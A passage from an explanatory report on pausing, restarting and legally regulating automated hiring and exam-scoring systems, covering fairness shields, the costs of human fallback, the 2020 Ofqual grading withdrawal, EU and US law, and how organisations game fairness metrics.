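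An override is necessary because a trigger can go off for a reason its designers did not foresee, such as a recruiting drive that brings in many inexperienced women. But a manager who urgently needs staff shouldn't be the one to approve it. Each override should also expire, since otherwise a single approval could permanently reduce the trigger to an alarm that no longer pauses the system.

The last part, rereading the applications already rejected, is the easiest to forget. Ruth's employer has rejected 180 women and 135 men. At six minutes each, rereading all 315 applications takes about 32 hours. Recruiters should include the men's applications because a faulty model may have wrongly rejected men too. But if the jobs are filled by then, reversing a rejection helps very little. The employer could avoid this by treating rejections as provisional until the next monthly check, though everyone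 would then wait longer for an answer.

### Fairness shields

Software can also keep a measure within its limit without pausing the system. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that reverses some of a model's recommendations before they become final decisions. For each person, the program receives their group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for changing it. It doesn't require any information about how the model works.

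Their example is a company in a country with two official languages, A and B, which wants speakers of both in its customer-service team. Suppose the company will consider 100 candidates, and the final acceptance rates for the two languages may differ by at most 10 percentage points. It has accepted 25 of 50 A speakers and 19 of 48 B speakers. The last two candidates both speak B, so the company has to accept at least one of them to reach 20 of 50, or 40%.

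The model recommends rejecting the first of the two remaining candidates. If the shield allows this, the last candidate must be accepted. The model accepts 40% of B speakers, so there is a 60% chance that the shield will have to reverse the model's recommendation for the last candidate. If a reversal carries an average penalty of 1, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.6. If the first candidate is clearly weak, reversing her rejection now might carry a penalty of 1, so the shield waits. If she is borderline, the penalty might be only 0.5, so the shield accepts her.

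To make such choices throughout the sequence, the shield's designers work backwards from the end. An ending within the limit has a future cost of 0 and an ending outside it an infinite cost. At every earlier point,

expected cost = average over possible next candidates of min(cost after keeping the recommendation, cost after reversing it + c),

where c is the cost of reversing that candidate's recommendation. Only the running counts matter, such as how many B speakers have applied and how many the company has accepted, so a computer can finish the calculation for 100 people in about a second.

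For a fixed number of people, the shield always meets the limit, though it reverses more decisions than necessary if its assumptions about future candidates are wrong. Repeating the same shield each period is less safe. Suppose 1 man and 99 women apply in one month and nobody advances, then 99 men and 1 woman apply the next month and everybody does. The gap is zero in each month, but over both months 99% of men and 1% of women have advanced. Cano and colleagues therefore designed another shield that recalculates each period from the full history. It met the limit in all their simulations, though the mathematical guarantee requires enough people from each group.

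Tests of the fixed-length shields used historical records of incomes, bank marketing, credit and criminal justice. The models breached the limit on selection rates in 44% of cases without a shield and in none with one. At a limit of 10 points, the shields reduced accuracy by less than 9% for every dataset and training method. The loss was much larger when the shield had to equalise acceptance rates among qualified people only, and exceeded 50% on the German credit records. That version also needs outcomes for rejected applicants, which employers lack.

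These shields do nothing while the measure is safe, then take full control near the limit. The newer energy shields of Cano and colleagues intervene at random, with a probability that rises with the imbalance. One version, for decisions that should favour two sides equally, reverses a decision that would add to the imbalance with probability 4 × (share − 0.5)², where "share" is the fraction of favourable decisions that one side has received. The probability is 4% when that share is 60%, 16% at 70% and 64% at 90%.

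Each test covered 500 people and allowed a gap of 15 points in the short run, with a target of 7.5 in the long run. The energy shield reversed about 25 decisions on average and left a final gap of 2.6 points. The older shield that recalculates each period reversed 6 decisions but left a gap of 7.2 points.

A shield lets a suspect model keep making decisions and reverses some of them to correct the totals, whereas a halt takes decisions away from the model. If a model becomes worse at judging women, a shield may advance more of them without choosing better among them. It also keeps the impact ratio steady, so an employer that monitors only the corrected ratio gets no alarm. The share of decisions reversed is a better measure. If a shield that normally changes 5 decisions in 100 starts to change 20, the employer should pause the model even though the ratio is still within its limit.

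Many people would also find it hard to accept how shields treat individuals. The last B speaker in the example gets the job because the company had turned away too many B speakers before her, while an equally good A speaker may not get it. With an energy shield, two identical candidates can get different results at random. When the groups are defined by sex or race, shields raise the same objection as separate cut-offs.

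### What a pause costs

Pausing the tool before it screens applicants for an average pymetrics position would leave recruiters with 2,400 applications to read. At an assumed six minutes each, that would take 240 hours, or six weeks for one full-time recruiter and one week for six.

An employer that can't find those hours can't use the fallback it wrote down. A recruiter with 40 hours could spend one minute on each application, or read the first 400 and ignore the rest, which would select people by how early they applied. A less time-consuming fallback is to have the software continue scoring and let recruiters read only the applications it would reject. At pymetrics's average rejection rate of 41.8%, that is about 1,000 applications and 100 hours. Recruiters would miss unsuitable people whom the software had advanced, but interviewers would meet them anyway.

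Exam agencies face larger bills. Texas estimated that full human scoring would cost $15 million to $20 million. The state would also have to find and train the scorers within weeks if a scoring engine failed midway through the testing season.

Delays also cause harm. Education Week (2024) reported that states generally test in April and May and should be able to release results by late June or early July. Pennsylvania, whose tests contain many hand-scored questions, planned to release its results in early November, though its many paper tests also account for some of the delay. Results that arrive in November come too late to help schools choose summer tutoring or plan autumn classes. In hiring, applicants who have to wait may take other jobs, and those with the most offers will probably leave first.

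The employer can compare these harms if it expresses them in the same unit. Let e_s be the share of applicants who get a wrong result from the faulty software, e_h the share who get one from the fallback, and d the harm of waiting as a fraction of the harm of a wrong result. Then a pause does more good than harm if

e_s − e_h > d.

Suppose the software is wrong about 8% of applicants and recruiters are wrong about 5%. Pausing the software and having recruiters decide instead prevents 30 wrong results per 1,000 applicants, but applicants wait longer. If the wait harms each person a fiftieth as much as a wrong result would, it does as much harm as 20 wrong results, and the pause is worthwhile. If it harms each person a twentieth as much, it does as much harm as 50 wrong results, and the employer should keep the software running while it looks for a faster fallback. If recruiters are wrong about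 9% of applicants, the pause leads to more wrong results, so it does harm even without any delay.

Few organisations know e_h, the error rate of their human fallback, because they usually treat human decisions as the right answer. To estimate it, an employer would need two recruiters to judge the same applications independently, and would still miss the mistakes both recruiters make. In ACT's test, two humans agreed with each other slightly less often than the engine agreed with a human, so replacing the engine with one human would not obviously have made the scores more accurate.

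A total also doesn't show who bears the errors. If the software's mistakes fall mainly on one group and the recruiters' mistakes are spread evenly, an employer may be right to pause the software even when the two totals are equal. The law may require the employer to suspend the system regardless of the totals.

### Restarting

During a pause, recruiters make the decisions, so the ordinary monitor measures the results of their decisions, not the model's output. The impact ratio may return to 0.95 even if the model is as faulty as before. The restart test therefore has to use the repaired model's own scores, computed in the background for current applicants.

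The restart limit should also be stricter than the pause limit. Suppose men's selection rate is 50% and women's is 40%, a true ratio of 0.80, and the employer tests only the ratio, using 300 applicants of each sex. If it both pauses and restarts at 0.80, the measured ratio will fall above and below the limit about equally often by chance. The software would then switch on and off every few months even though nobody had fixed anything. The table compares this limit with stricter restart limits.

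| Restart limit | Model still at 0.80 passes | Repaired model at 1.00 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% | over 99% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 73% |

A restart limit of 0.90 blocks most unrepaired models but also blocks one repaired model in ten. A limit of 0.95 would block more than a quarter of repaired models, and each failed test means another round of human reading for the employer. Including more applicants in the test would reduce both the number of unrepaired models that pass and the number of repaired models that fail.

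Repeating the test until the model passes would undo this protection. An unrepaired model with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The employer should also require an explanation of the fault and a specific repair before each new attempt.

A paused system could be restarted in stages, the way New Zealand introduced automated scoring for its national literacy writing test. The qualifications authority first used the model only for quality checks, in the second assessment round of 2025. An outside review in early 2026 gave it the confidence to use the model for live marking, and a second review examined the first live round. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) reports that the model's exact agreement with human markers, who did not see its scores, rose from 72.7% to 79.6% between the two rounds.

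This rise doesn't show that retraining improved the model, because the authority selected different kinds of difficult answers for human marking in each round, and the questions and students also differed. Dong and Darr recommend considering a random sample, which would give a better estimate of overall performance. An organisation testing a repair should choose cases the same way before and after it.

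### New Hampshire's return to human scoring in 2024

New Hampshire's education department switched to human scoring before the 2024 tests because of the known gap in the engine's training, without waiting for scoring errors to appear. Humans normally scored 15% to 25% of the essays, Gibson reported, so they had to read roughly four to seven times as many.

Schools gave the writing test early to allow time for hand scoring. SAU 24 (2024), a local school administration, gave this reason in a letter to parents for holding the test on 4–15 March, while the reading and mathematics tests took place in April. The letter also said that results were generally available immediately after a test. But scoring of the new writing prompts was "still ongoing" in late July, according to the agenda of the New Hampshire Department of Education's *Technical Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). In the agenda,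 the department also asked advisers how the state could introduce new marking criteria without "another delay in score reporting".

The cost was considerable, but the state paused at a good time. No student had received a score from the untrained engine, so there were no results to correct.

### England's withdrawal of its grading model in 2020

England cancelled its school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Education secretary Gavin Williamson told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to arrange calculated grades that kept standards broadly in line with earlier years. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* describes how all four UK countries combined such information with data on the past attainment of the students, earlier year groups or both.

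A-level students received their grades on 13 August. The model had lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Ofqual withdrew the model four days after students received their grades.

No monitor had found a breach, and Ofqual's checks had found that the model did not widen the gap in results between social groups. In September, Ofqual's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that the approach had failed to win public confidence even while "operating exactly as we had intended it to". Ofqual also knew in advance that a problem involving able students at schools with poor past results would affect about 0.2% of grades. It could not tell which of those grades were wrong, so it left them to appeals.

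The model's results were less reassuring when compared with the grades teachers had submitted. It reduced the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for students from poorer backgrounds and 8.3 points for those from richer ones. Ofqual replied that final grades are what affect students' lives, and that the gaps in final grades were similar to those in earlier years. Both comparisons are accurate, so a pause trigger would have had to specify beforehand which one to use. The larger reduction for poorer students could be justified if teachers had graded them more generously than richer students.

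In the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Taylor gave MPs a better explanation of why students objected. If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 of them miss it in the exam in a normal year. Without an exam, the model in effect had to select those 200, and each of them could reasonably say that an A had been the likely result. A limit on the overall distribution of grades could not detect that grievance.

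The decision to withdraw the model was confused because nobody had settled in advance who could make it or what would follow. Shortly before results day, Williamson had announced that students could appeal on the basis of mock exams. Ofqual agreed rules for these appeals with his department and, as it understood, his office, and published them at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. By about eight that evening, Williamson had telephoned to object. Ofqual's board met at around ten, and on Sunday evening it decided to use the teachers' grades.

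By then the board expected the mock-exam route to give 85% to 90% of candidates their teachers' grades, while a few would miss out because they had no suitable mock. Processing the mock-exam appeals would also have taken time that students needed to secure university places. In *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, Williamson (2020) said that the model had caused more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. Scotland had already abandoned its own model days before, and the chair of the House of Commons Education Committee said Ofqual had ignored repeated warnings.

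*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020) announced that, as the fallback, each student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Ofqual could do this quickly because schools had submitted teachers' grades in June. It applied the change retrospectively to A-level students (*Changes to awarding GCSE AS A level EPQ AEA summer 2020*) and used it for younger students' GCSE results later that week.

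Nobody lost a grade under the fallback, but it had its own errors. Taylor noted that teachers vary considerably in how generously they grade, so two students of equal ability could now get different results because one had a stricter teacher. Taking the higher of two grades also kept every error in a student's favour, so results had to rise overall. Students taking exams the following year would compete for some of the same places against people with these grades.

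In England and New Hampshire, officials decided to stop, and in Austria the data protection authority banned the job-seeker model. The monitoring that Texas and ACT describe also leaves the decision to staff. None of these systems halted itself at a preset limit. Some hiring software may have done so without outsiders hearing of it, because employers rarely have a reason to publicise a halt.

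## What the law requires

The main laws in the EU and the United States don't require any employer or exam agency to install a pause trigger. The EU's AI Act requires an organisation to suspend a risky system but sets no numerical threshold for that risk. The US guidelines on hiring tests set a threshold, an impact ratio of 0.8, but an employer below it may keep using the test if it can justify it. New York City requires employers to publish their impact ratios but lets them keep using their hiring tools whatever the ratios are.

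### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* guide gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example, and its *Education and vocational training* guide covers automated admissions. INNOQ's *Annex III*, an unofficial summary, also lists systems that assess what students have learned or monitor their behaviour in exams. Ruth's employer and Tomás's testing agency would both have to comply if they were in the EU.

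The duties for hiring and education were to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, so there is still time to prepare.

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 9, the provider has to test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand, and Article 15 requires it to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The act therefore requires thresholds but lets the provider choose them, so one provider could promise a kappa of 0.70 for its essay-scoring engine and another 0.85.

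Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must also build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse any single result, and can halt the whole system with a "stop" button or something similar. The article doesn't require a monitor that triggers the stop automatically. The system must stop in a "safe state", which is harder to picture for hiring software than for a machine tool. If the software stops and nobody reads the applications, the applicants wait, and the article doesn't mention a fallback.

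Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Such awareness may not help much. In the European Commission's own hiring experiment, professionals who had been warned that the model might lead them to discriminate still adopted its bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor an AI system according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. "Risk" here means a potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose.

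Of all the rules that apply to employers and exam agencies, this one comes closest to a pause trigger, because suspension is compulsory once someone decides that the condition is met. At Ruth's employer, women advance at 0.73 times the rate of men, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. One lawyer would say this meets the condition, because equal treatment of the sexes is a fundamental right. Another would first ask whether the men had more relevant experience.

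An employer can settle in advance what counts as a reason to suspect a risk by writing down its own limit. Once that limit was crossed, it could hardly deny having a reason. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against writing down a strict limit. The best protection against that is for the provider to name a measure and a limit in the instructions for use, because deployers must follow those instructions and so cannot choose to go without a limit.

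Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a sudden drop in women's selection rate, but an employer that evaluates new staff after a year may by then have deleted the records of how the software scored them.

The provider has a separate duty to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if it has reason to think the system doesn't conform to the act, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it. One employer's report could therefore lead the provider to halt the system for every other customer. This matters in hiring because each customer can see only its own applicants.

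If neither company acts, the national authority can order a correction or take the system off the market. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (for large companies, whichever is higher).

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can have their case routed to a human, but only if they request it. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how the system treats applicants as a whole.

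### Platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and delivery services. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and those national laws bind the platforms, not the directive itself.

Platforms have to oversee their automated systems. At least every two years, they must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed a worker's rights, they must take the necessary steps to prevent such decisions in future, including modifying or discontinuing the system where appropriate. The directive doesn't define a high risk in numbers, so the platform is the first to judge whether a risk is high.

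Because evaluations can be two years apart, a change that starts to lower one group's ratings the day after an evaluation could continue until the next one, unless the platform's everyday oversight catches it. The directive is stricter about individual decisions. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand a review. A driver who would otherwise lose her income because her rating fell below a cut-off is therefore entitled to a decision by a person, though that person may agree with the software.

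### Title VII and the Uniform Guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against discrimination at work based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers intentional discrimination and also "disparate impact", where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high-school education or a passing test score for certain jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants more often and were not significantly related to doing the work.

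Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps. First, the applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer then shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. The statute sets no ratio for identifying a disparity, and it doesn't require employers to monitor for disparities or to stop using a practice when one appears.

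Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, larger employers should check each job for adverse impact at least once a year. An employer that breaches the four-fifths rule is supposed to validate its test or change it to remove the disparity, but it need not stop hiring while it does so.

Federal agencies are withdrawing the guidelines one at a time. The federal personnel office removed them from its civil-service rules on 31 July 2026, and the Labor Department's version for government contractors ended on 26 October, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC's version is the one that matters to most private employers. On 16 October the commission sent the White House office that reviews regulations a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts. In its agenda, it projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. No publication had been reported by early December, so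 the 1978 text still appears to be in force for private employers.

If the guidelines were withdrawn, Title VII would still require employers to justify a test that causes a disparity, but they would no longer have the instructions they have used for almost fifty years. Courts may continue to treat the guidelines' validation principles as persuasive.

For applicants, the bigger change is in who enforces the law. The EEOC rejects disparate-impact liability in its priorities through 2029, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Eliminates Decades-Old Affirmative Action Guidelines*. The National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) predicts that the agency will keep issuing right-to-sue letters in disparate-impact cases instead of pursuing them. Such a letter lets an applicant sue at her own expense. But Ruth knows only that she was rejected. She can't see the selection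 rates for women and men, and without them she has no reason to sue.

The rates may also become harder to obtain. For nearly 60 years, private employers with 100 or more employees have filed the EEO-1, an annual report on their staff by job category, race and sex. In 2026 the EEOC didn't open the filing period for the previous year's data, and on 9 November it sent the White House, for review, a final rule that would abolish the report (*EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting*, by the law firm Duane Morris, 2026). The commission estimates that the reports cost about 110,000 filers a total of $273 million a year.

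Monitoring could continue without the EEO-1 alone, because that report counts employees and impact ratios are calculated from applicant data. The EEOC's separate plan to drop the guidelines' record-keeping rules would hinder monitoring more, because those rules do cover applicants. The plan had not reached public comment when the National Law Review described it in October.

### The Justice Department's case against statistical limits

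On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair had asked for the opinion and, according to the Justice Department, welcomed it.

The lawyers start from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which the Supreme Court reads as a right to equal treatment, not equal results. The government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so. They argue that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. If an employer can be liable for that disparity regardless of its intentions, the easiest protection is to watch the racial results and adjust decisions until they look safe. The lawyers conclude that this liability leads employers to discriminate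 by race, which the law forbids.

The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. White firefighters in New Haven did better than others on a promotion exam. The city could use the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them because of the race of the people who had passed. It chose to discard them, and the Court held that doing so was itself discrimination.

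The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate-impact claims, with a statistical gap serving as evidence that an employer may have discriminated on purpose, but its proposed conditions would make most claims hard to win. An employer would only have to show that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The applicant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an alternative with less impact would work equally well at no greater cost.

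The lawyers object most strongly to the guidelines' validation rules. A study comparing test scores with job performance must document 34 "essential" items, and they argue that this burden will tempt employers to balance their numbers by race instead. They also point out that employers can't know whether they need a study until they have compared the groups, so the rules require them to think about race from the start. The opinion does not discuss the four-fifths rule, but the last point applies to any monitor that computes an impact ratio.

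### Replies to the opinion

One reply is that existing law doesn't punish a statistical gap by itself. The National Law Review's *EEOC Pulls Criminal History Guidance; But Employers Must Not Overcorrect* (2026), which is about criminal records and doesn't respond to the opinion, notes that a disparity alone doesn't establish intent or liability. An employer whose test predicts good work can keep using it whatever the ratio between groups' selection rates, so the employer doesn't need a quota.

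The Office of Legal Counsel would answer that the defence exists in law but costs too much to use. The disagreement is then largely about how employers respond to a low ratio. The limit works as intended if most of them drop a useless question or validate a good test, but the Office is right if most of them quietly favour some applicants by race. Its opinion relies on court cases, above all *Ricci*, and contains no estimate of how often either happens. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bans adjusting scores or cut-offs by race or sex, which is the most direct way to balance the numbers.

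A second difficulty is that Duke Power lost *Griggs* even though the lower courts had found that it did not intend to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that this finding was doubtful, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That history makes *Griggs* look more like a case about hidden intent. But the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of hiring practices and not only at their motives, and Congress later put disparate impact into the statute.

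The opinion also sets a standard that almost any hiring model could meet. A model fitted to 50 successful employees has at least a plausible connection with the job, even if nobody has checked whether it predicts anything. An applicant would then have to prove that an equally good alternative exists. This is easier with software than it would be with a recruiter, because a vendor can train several versions of a model and compare their accuracy and impact ratios. But applicants can't make that comparison themselves, because only the vendor has the model and the data.

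Courts can reject the opinion because it states the executive branch's position and does not bind judges. The National Law Review reported that fourteen state attorneys general have since issued joint guidance that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable.

In the meantime, an employer has to plan for both views. The lawyers count even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and they cite cases that extend the reasoning to sex. On that view, a fairness shield that reverses decisions to bring two groups' totals together is plainly unlawful, and retraining a model until its impact ratio reaches 0.90 is risky. It is safer to let the alarm start an inquiry. If the inquiry finds a question unrelated to the work, the employer can remove it on the grounds that it makes the model worse at judging everybody, and the employer should record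 that reason.

### Private lawsuits and *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time. Workday denies the allegation and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

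In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a case against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory holds, a vendor can't leave all responsibility for monitoring to its customers. In May 2025 the judge also preliminarily allowed other rejected applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. The judge did not find in either ruling that Workday's software discriminates.

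The federal retreat affects the group's claim less than it would affect a claim about race. The group's claim rests on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion because the Constitution treats age differently from race. The withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines doesn't affect the claim, because they never covered age. However, an employer can defend itself under the Act by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is usually easier than showing business necessity.

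Lawsuits are a slow safeguard. More than two years passed between Mobley's first complaint and the decision that others could join him, and the software could remain in use throughout. A court can order an employer or vendor to change or stop a practice, but normally only after finding a violation, or in an urgent case where the harm could not be repaired later.

Employers also can't assume that the EEOC's new priorities protect them from claims of deliberate discrimination. iTutorGroup's alleged age cut-offs would be illegal even under the narrowest reading of the law.

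### Federal agencies' own systems

The US government has set a stricter rule for itself than for private employers. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, including systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's access to employment or education. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

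The memorandum requires agencies to monitor their AI systems and to stop using a system if they haven't followed the required practices for it. It sets no error rate or impact ratio that would trigger a halt. An agency could test a résumé screener thoroughly, find an impact ratio of 0.73, and still have to decide whether that is acceptable. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system in writing, for example if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical work.

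### American schools and exams

Title VII doesn't apply to a student's exam score. Federal education law requires state tests to be valid and reliable, and outside experts review each state's evidence for the Education Department. But the law sets no minimum level of agreement between a scoring engine and a human scorer. The limits Texas applies come from testing research and the state's own decisions.

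Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in schools that receive federal money. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. That left federal agencies to enforce rules against disparate impact, and the Justice Department removed those rules from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. If a proctoring system wrongly flags a child, perhaps because it works badly on darker skin, federal disparate-impact law therefore offers the family little help.

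State law can go further by setting a numeric threshold. The Texas statute on automatic rescoring sets one at one point below the next performance level, but it applies to a single student's result and does not pause the scoring engine.

### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, at least ten business days beforehand.

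The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied. The city's guidance confirms that the law doesn't require any specific action in response to the audit. Employers must stop using a tool only if its audit is missing or outdated. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The law covers only tools that largely replace or steer human judgement, a definition that leaves employers room to avoid it.

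Publication could still put pressure on employers, because applicants, journalists and lawyers can read the figures. But the figures may not describe the decisions applicants face. If a tool gives a score, the auditor counts everyone above the median as selected, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If an employer interviews only the highest scorers, the published ratio can be well above the actual one, as with Eightfold's median method. The auditor may also leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is statistically sensible but gives its members no information.

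### Illinois, New Jersey, California and Colorado

Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about them. From 1 June 2027, Illinois law will cover disparate impact in employment more generally, according to the National Law Review. New Jersey has adopted disparate impact rules that explicitly cover automated employment tools. Neither state prescribes a monitor or a ratio for detecting discriminatory effects. Both hold employers liable for those effects but let them decide how to prevent discrimination.

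California's civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, take a similar approach but give employers a reason to monitor. A court or agency may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. If an employer found a ratio of 0.60 and did nothing, its inaction would therefore weaken its position further. The rules also require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, which is eight times the EU's minimum for logs and long enough to compare scores with later job performance.

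In September 2026, California added a law on firing workers by AI alone. It concerns how an employer decides about an individual worker, so it belongs with routing rather than with limits on the whole system.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the most ambitious state law when it passed, covered both employment and education. It required deployers to review each high-risk system for discrimination every year and report any they found to the state's attorney general within 90 days. They also had to offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. The act set no numerical threshold and did not require deployers to stop using a system. In 2025, lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is better read as an example of such a law than as a guide to an employer's present duties.

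A December 2025 executive order asserts that federal AI policy overrides state regulation. It is still unclear how far the courts would let it displace these state rules.

### The laws compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Halt" means a duty to stop the system, apart from any order a court might make.

| Law | Monitoring required? | Number set? | Halt required? | Who decides? | Status |
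|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No, the provider sets its own | Yes, if there is reason to see a risk | Deployer and provider, then the national authority | Applies to hiring and education from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes, with an evaluation at least every two years | No | Where appropriate, if the risk of discrimination is high | Platform, then national authorities | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
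| US Title VII | No | No | No | Courts | In force |
| US Uniform Guidelines | Yes, yearly for larger employers | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | No, justify or change the test | Employer, then the EEOC | Withdrawal sent for review, publication not reported |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | No | Yes, if required practices are missing | The federal agency, which can grant waivers | In force for federal agencies |
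| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly audit | No, ratios only published | Only without a current audit | Employer, then the city | In force |
| Illinois and New Jersey rules | No | No | No | State agencies and courts | In force, wider Illinois rule from June 2027 |
| California civil-rights rules | No, but testing counts in a dispute | No | No | State agency and courts | In force |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 text | Yes, yearly | No | No | Deployer, then the attorney general | Start postponed in 2025 |

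## How the limits are gamed

Most of the laws compared above leave an important choice to the organisation they regulate. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of an essay-scoring engine sets its own accuracy limit, and a New York employer decides whether the city's audit law applies to its software. An organisation that makes such a choice after seeing its results can make sure it passes. Teachers marking exams near a pass mark can also influence the result, and so can the applicants and students whose work the software scores.

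### Choosing the measure that passes

An employer with an impact ratio of 0.73 can change what it reports instead of how it hires. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the practice of publishing the fairness metrics a system passes and suppressing those it fails. The organisation can keep one metric and vary the groups it compares (intra-metric hacking), or keep the groups and search for a metric that makes them look equal (inter-metric hacking). Such a metric often exists, because a model generally can't satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once when the groups differ.

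Ruth's employer advanced 165 of 300 men and 120 of 300 women. Suppose 80% of the people advanced in each group turn out to be suitable, or 132 men and 96 women. The employer could then say its software is "equally accurate for men and women" and leave out the selection rates. The statement would be true of the people who advanced, but it wouldn't help the women who were rejected.

Pooling jobs or choosing which dates to audit can hide a breach in the same way. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York City's rules let an audit exclude time periods if the employer discloses the exclusion. In the earlier example, a software update at the end of October lowered women's selection rate. An audit that left out November and December would report a ratio of 1, although the ratio for those two months was 0.70.

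An employer choosing among four metrics, three groupings, three time windows and two model versions has 72 possible results, and the public sees one. How often employers pick the most favourable result is hard to tell, because they don't publish the others. An employer may also make a favourable choice honestly. ProPublica's journalists and the company Northpointe reached opposite conclusions about COMPAS, a criminal-justice tool, by using different metrics, and *Fairness Hacking* does not accuse either of picking a metric to suit its conclusion.

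The simplest remedy is to write down the measure, grouping and period before anyone sees the data, as in the eight-part trigger for Ruth's employer. Where several choices are reasonable, *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes a multiverse analysis, which calculates the result for every combination of choices. If 65 of the 72 results breach the limit, a reader can see that the seven within it are exceptions.

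### D-hacking

A model can also pass a fairness test because someone selected it for its result on that test. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use "d-hacking", short for "discrimination hacking", to mean choosing a model that looks fair on a particular sample but turns out to be unfair in use. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that is statistically significant. A developer can d-hack deliberately or by accident.

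Suppose a vendor builds 20 equally accurate models for Ruth's employer. Each would advance 50% of men and 37.5% of women in the long run, so all 20 have a true impact ratio of 0.75. The vendor tests each model on a different random sample of 300 men and 300 women. At that sample size, the measured ratio is typically off by about 0.07. About a quarter of the models will score 0.80 or higher by luck, and the best of the 20 will score about 0.89 on average. The vendor picks that one and reports its measured ratio. The employer believes the model's ratio is comfortably above 0.80, but the model advances women at 0.75 times the rate of men.

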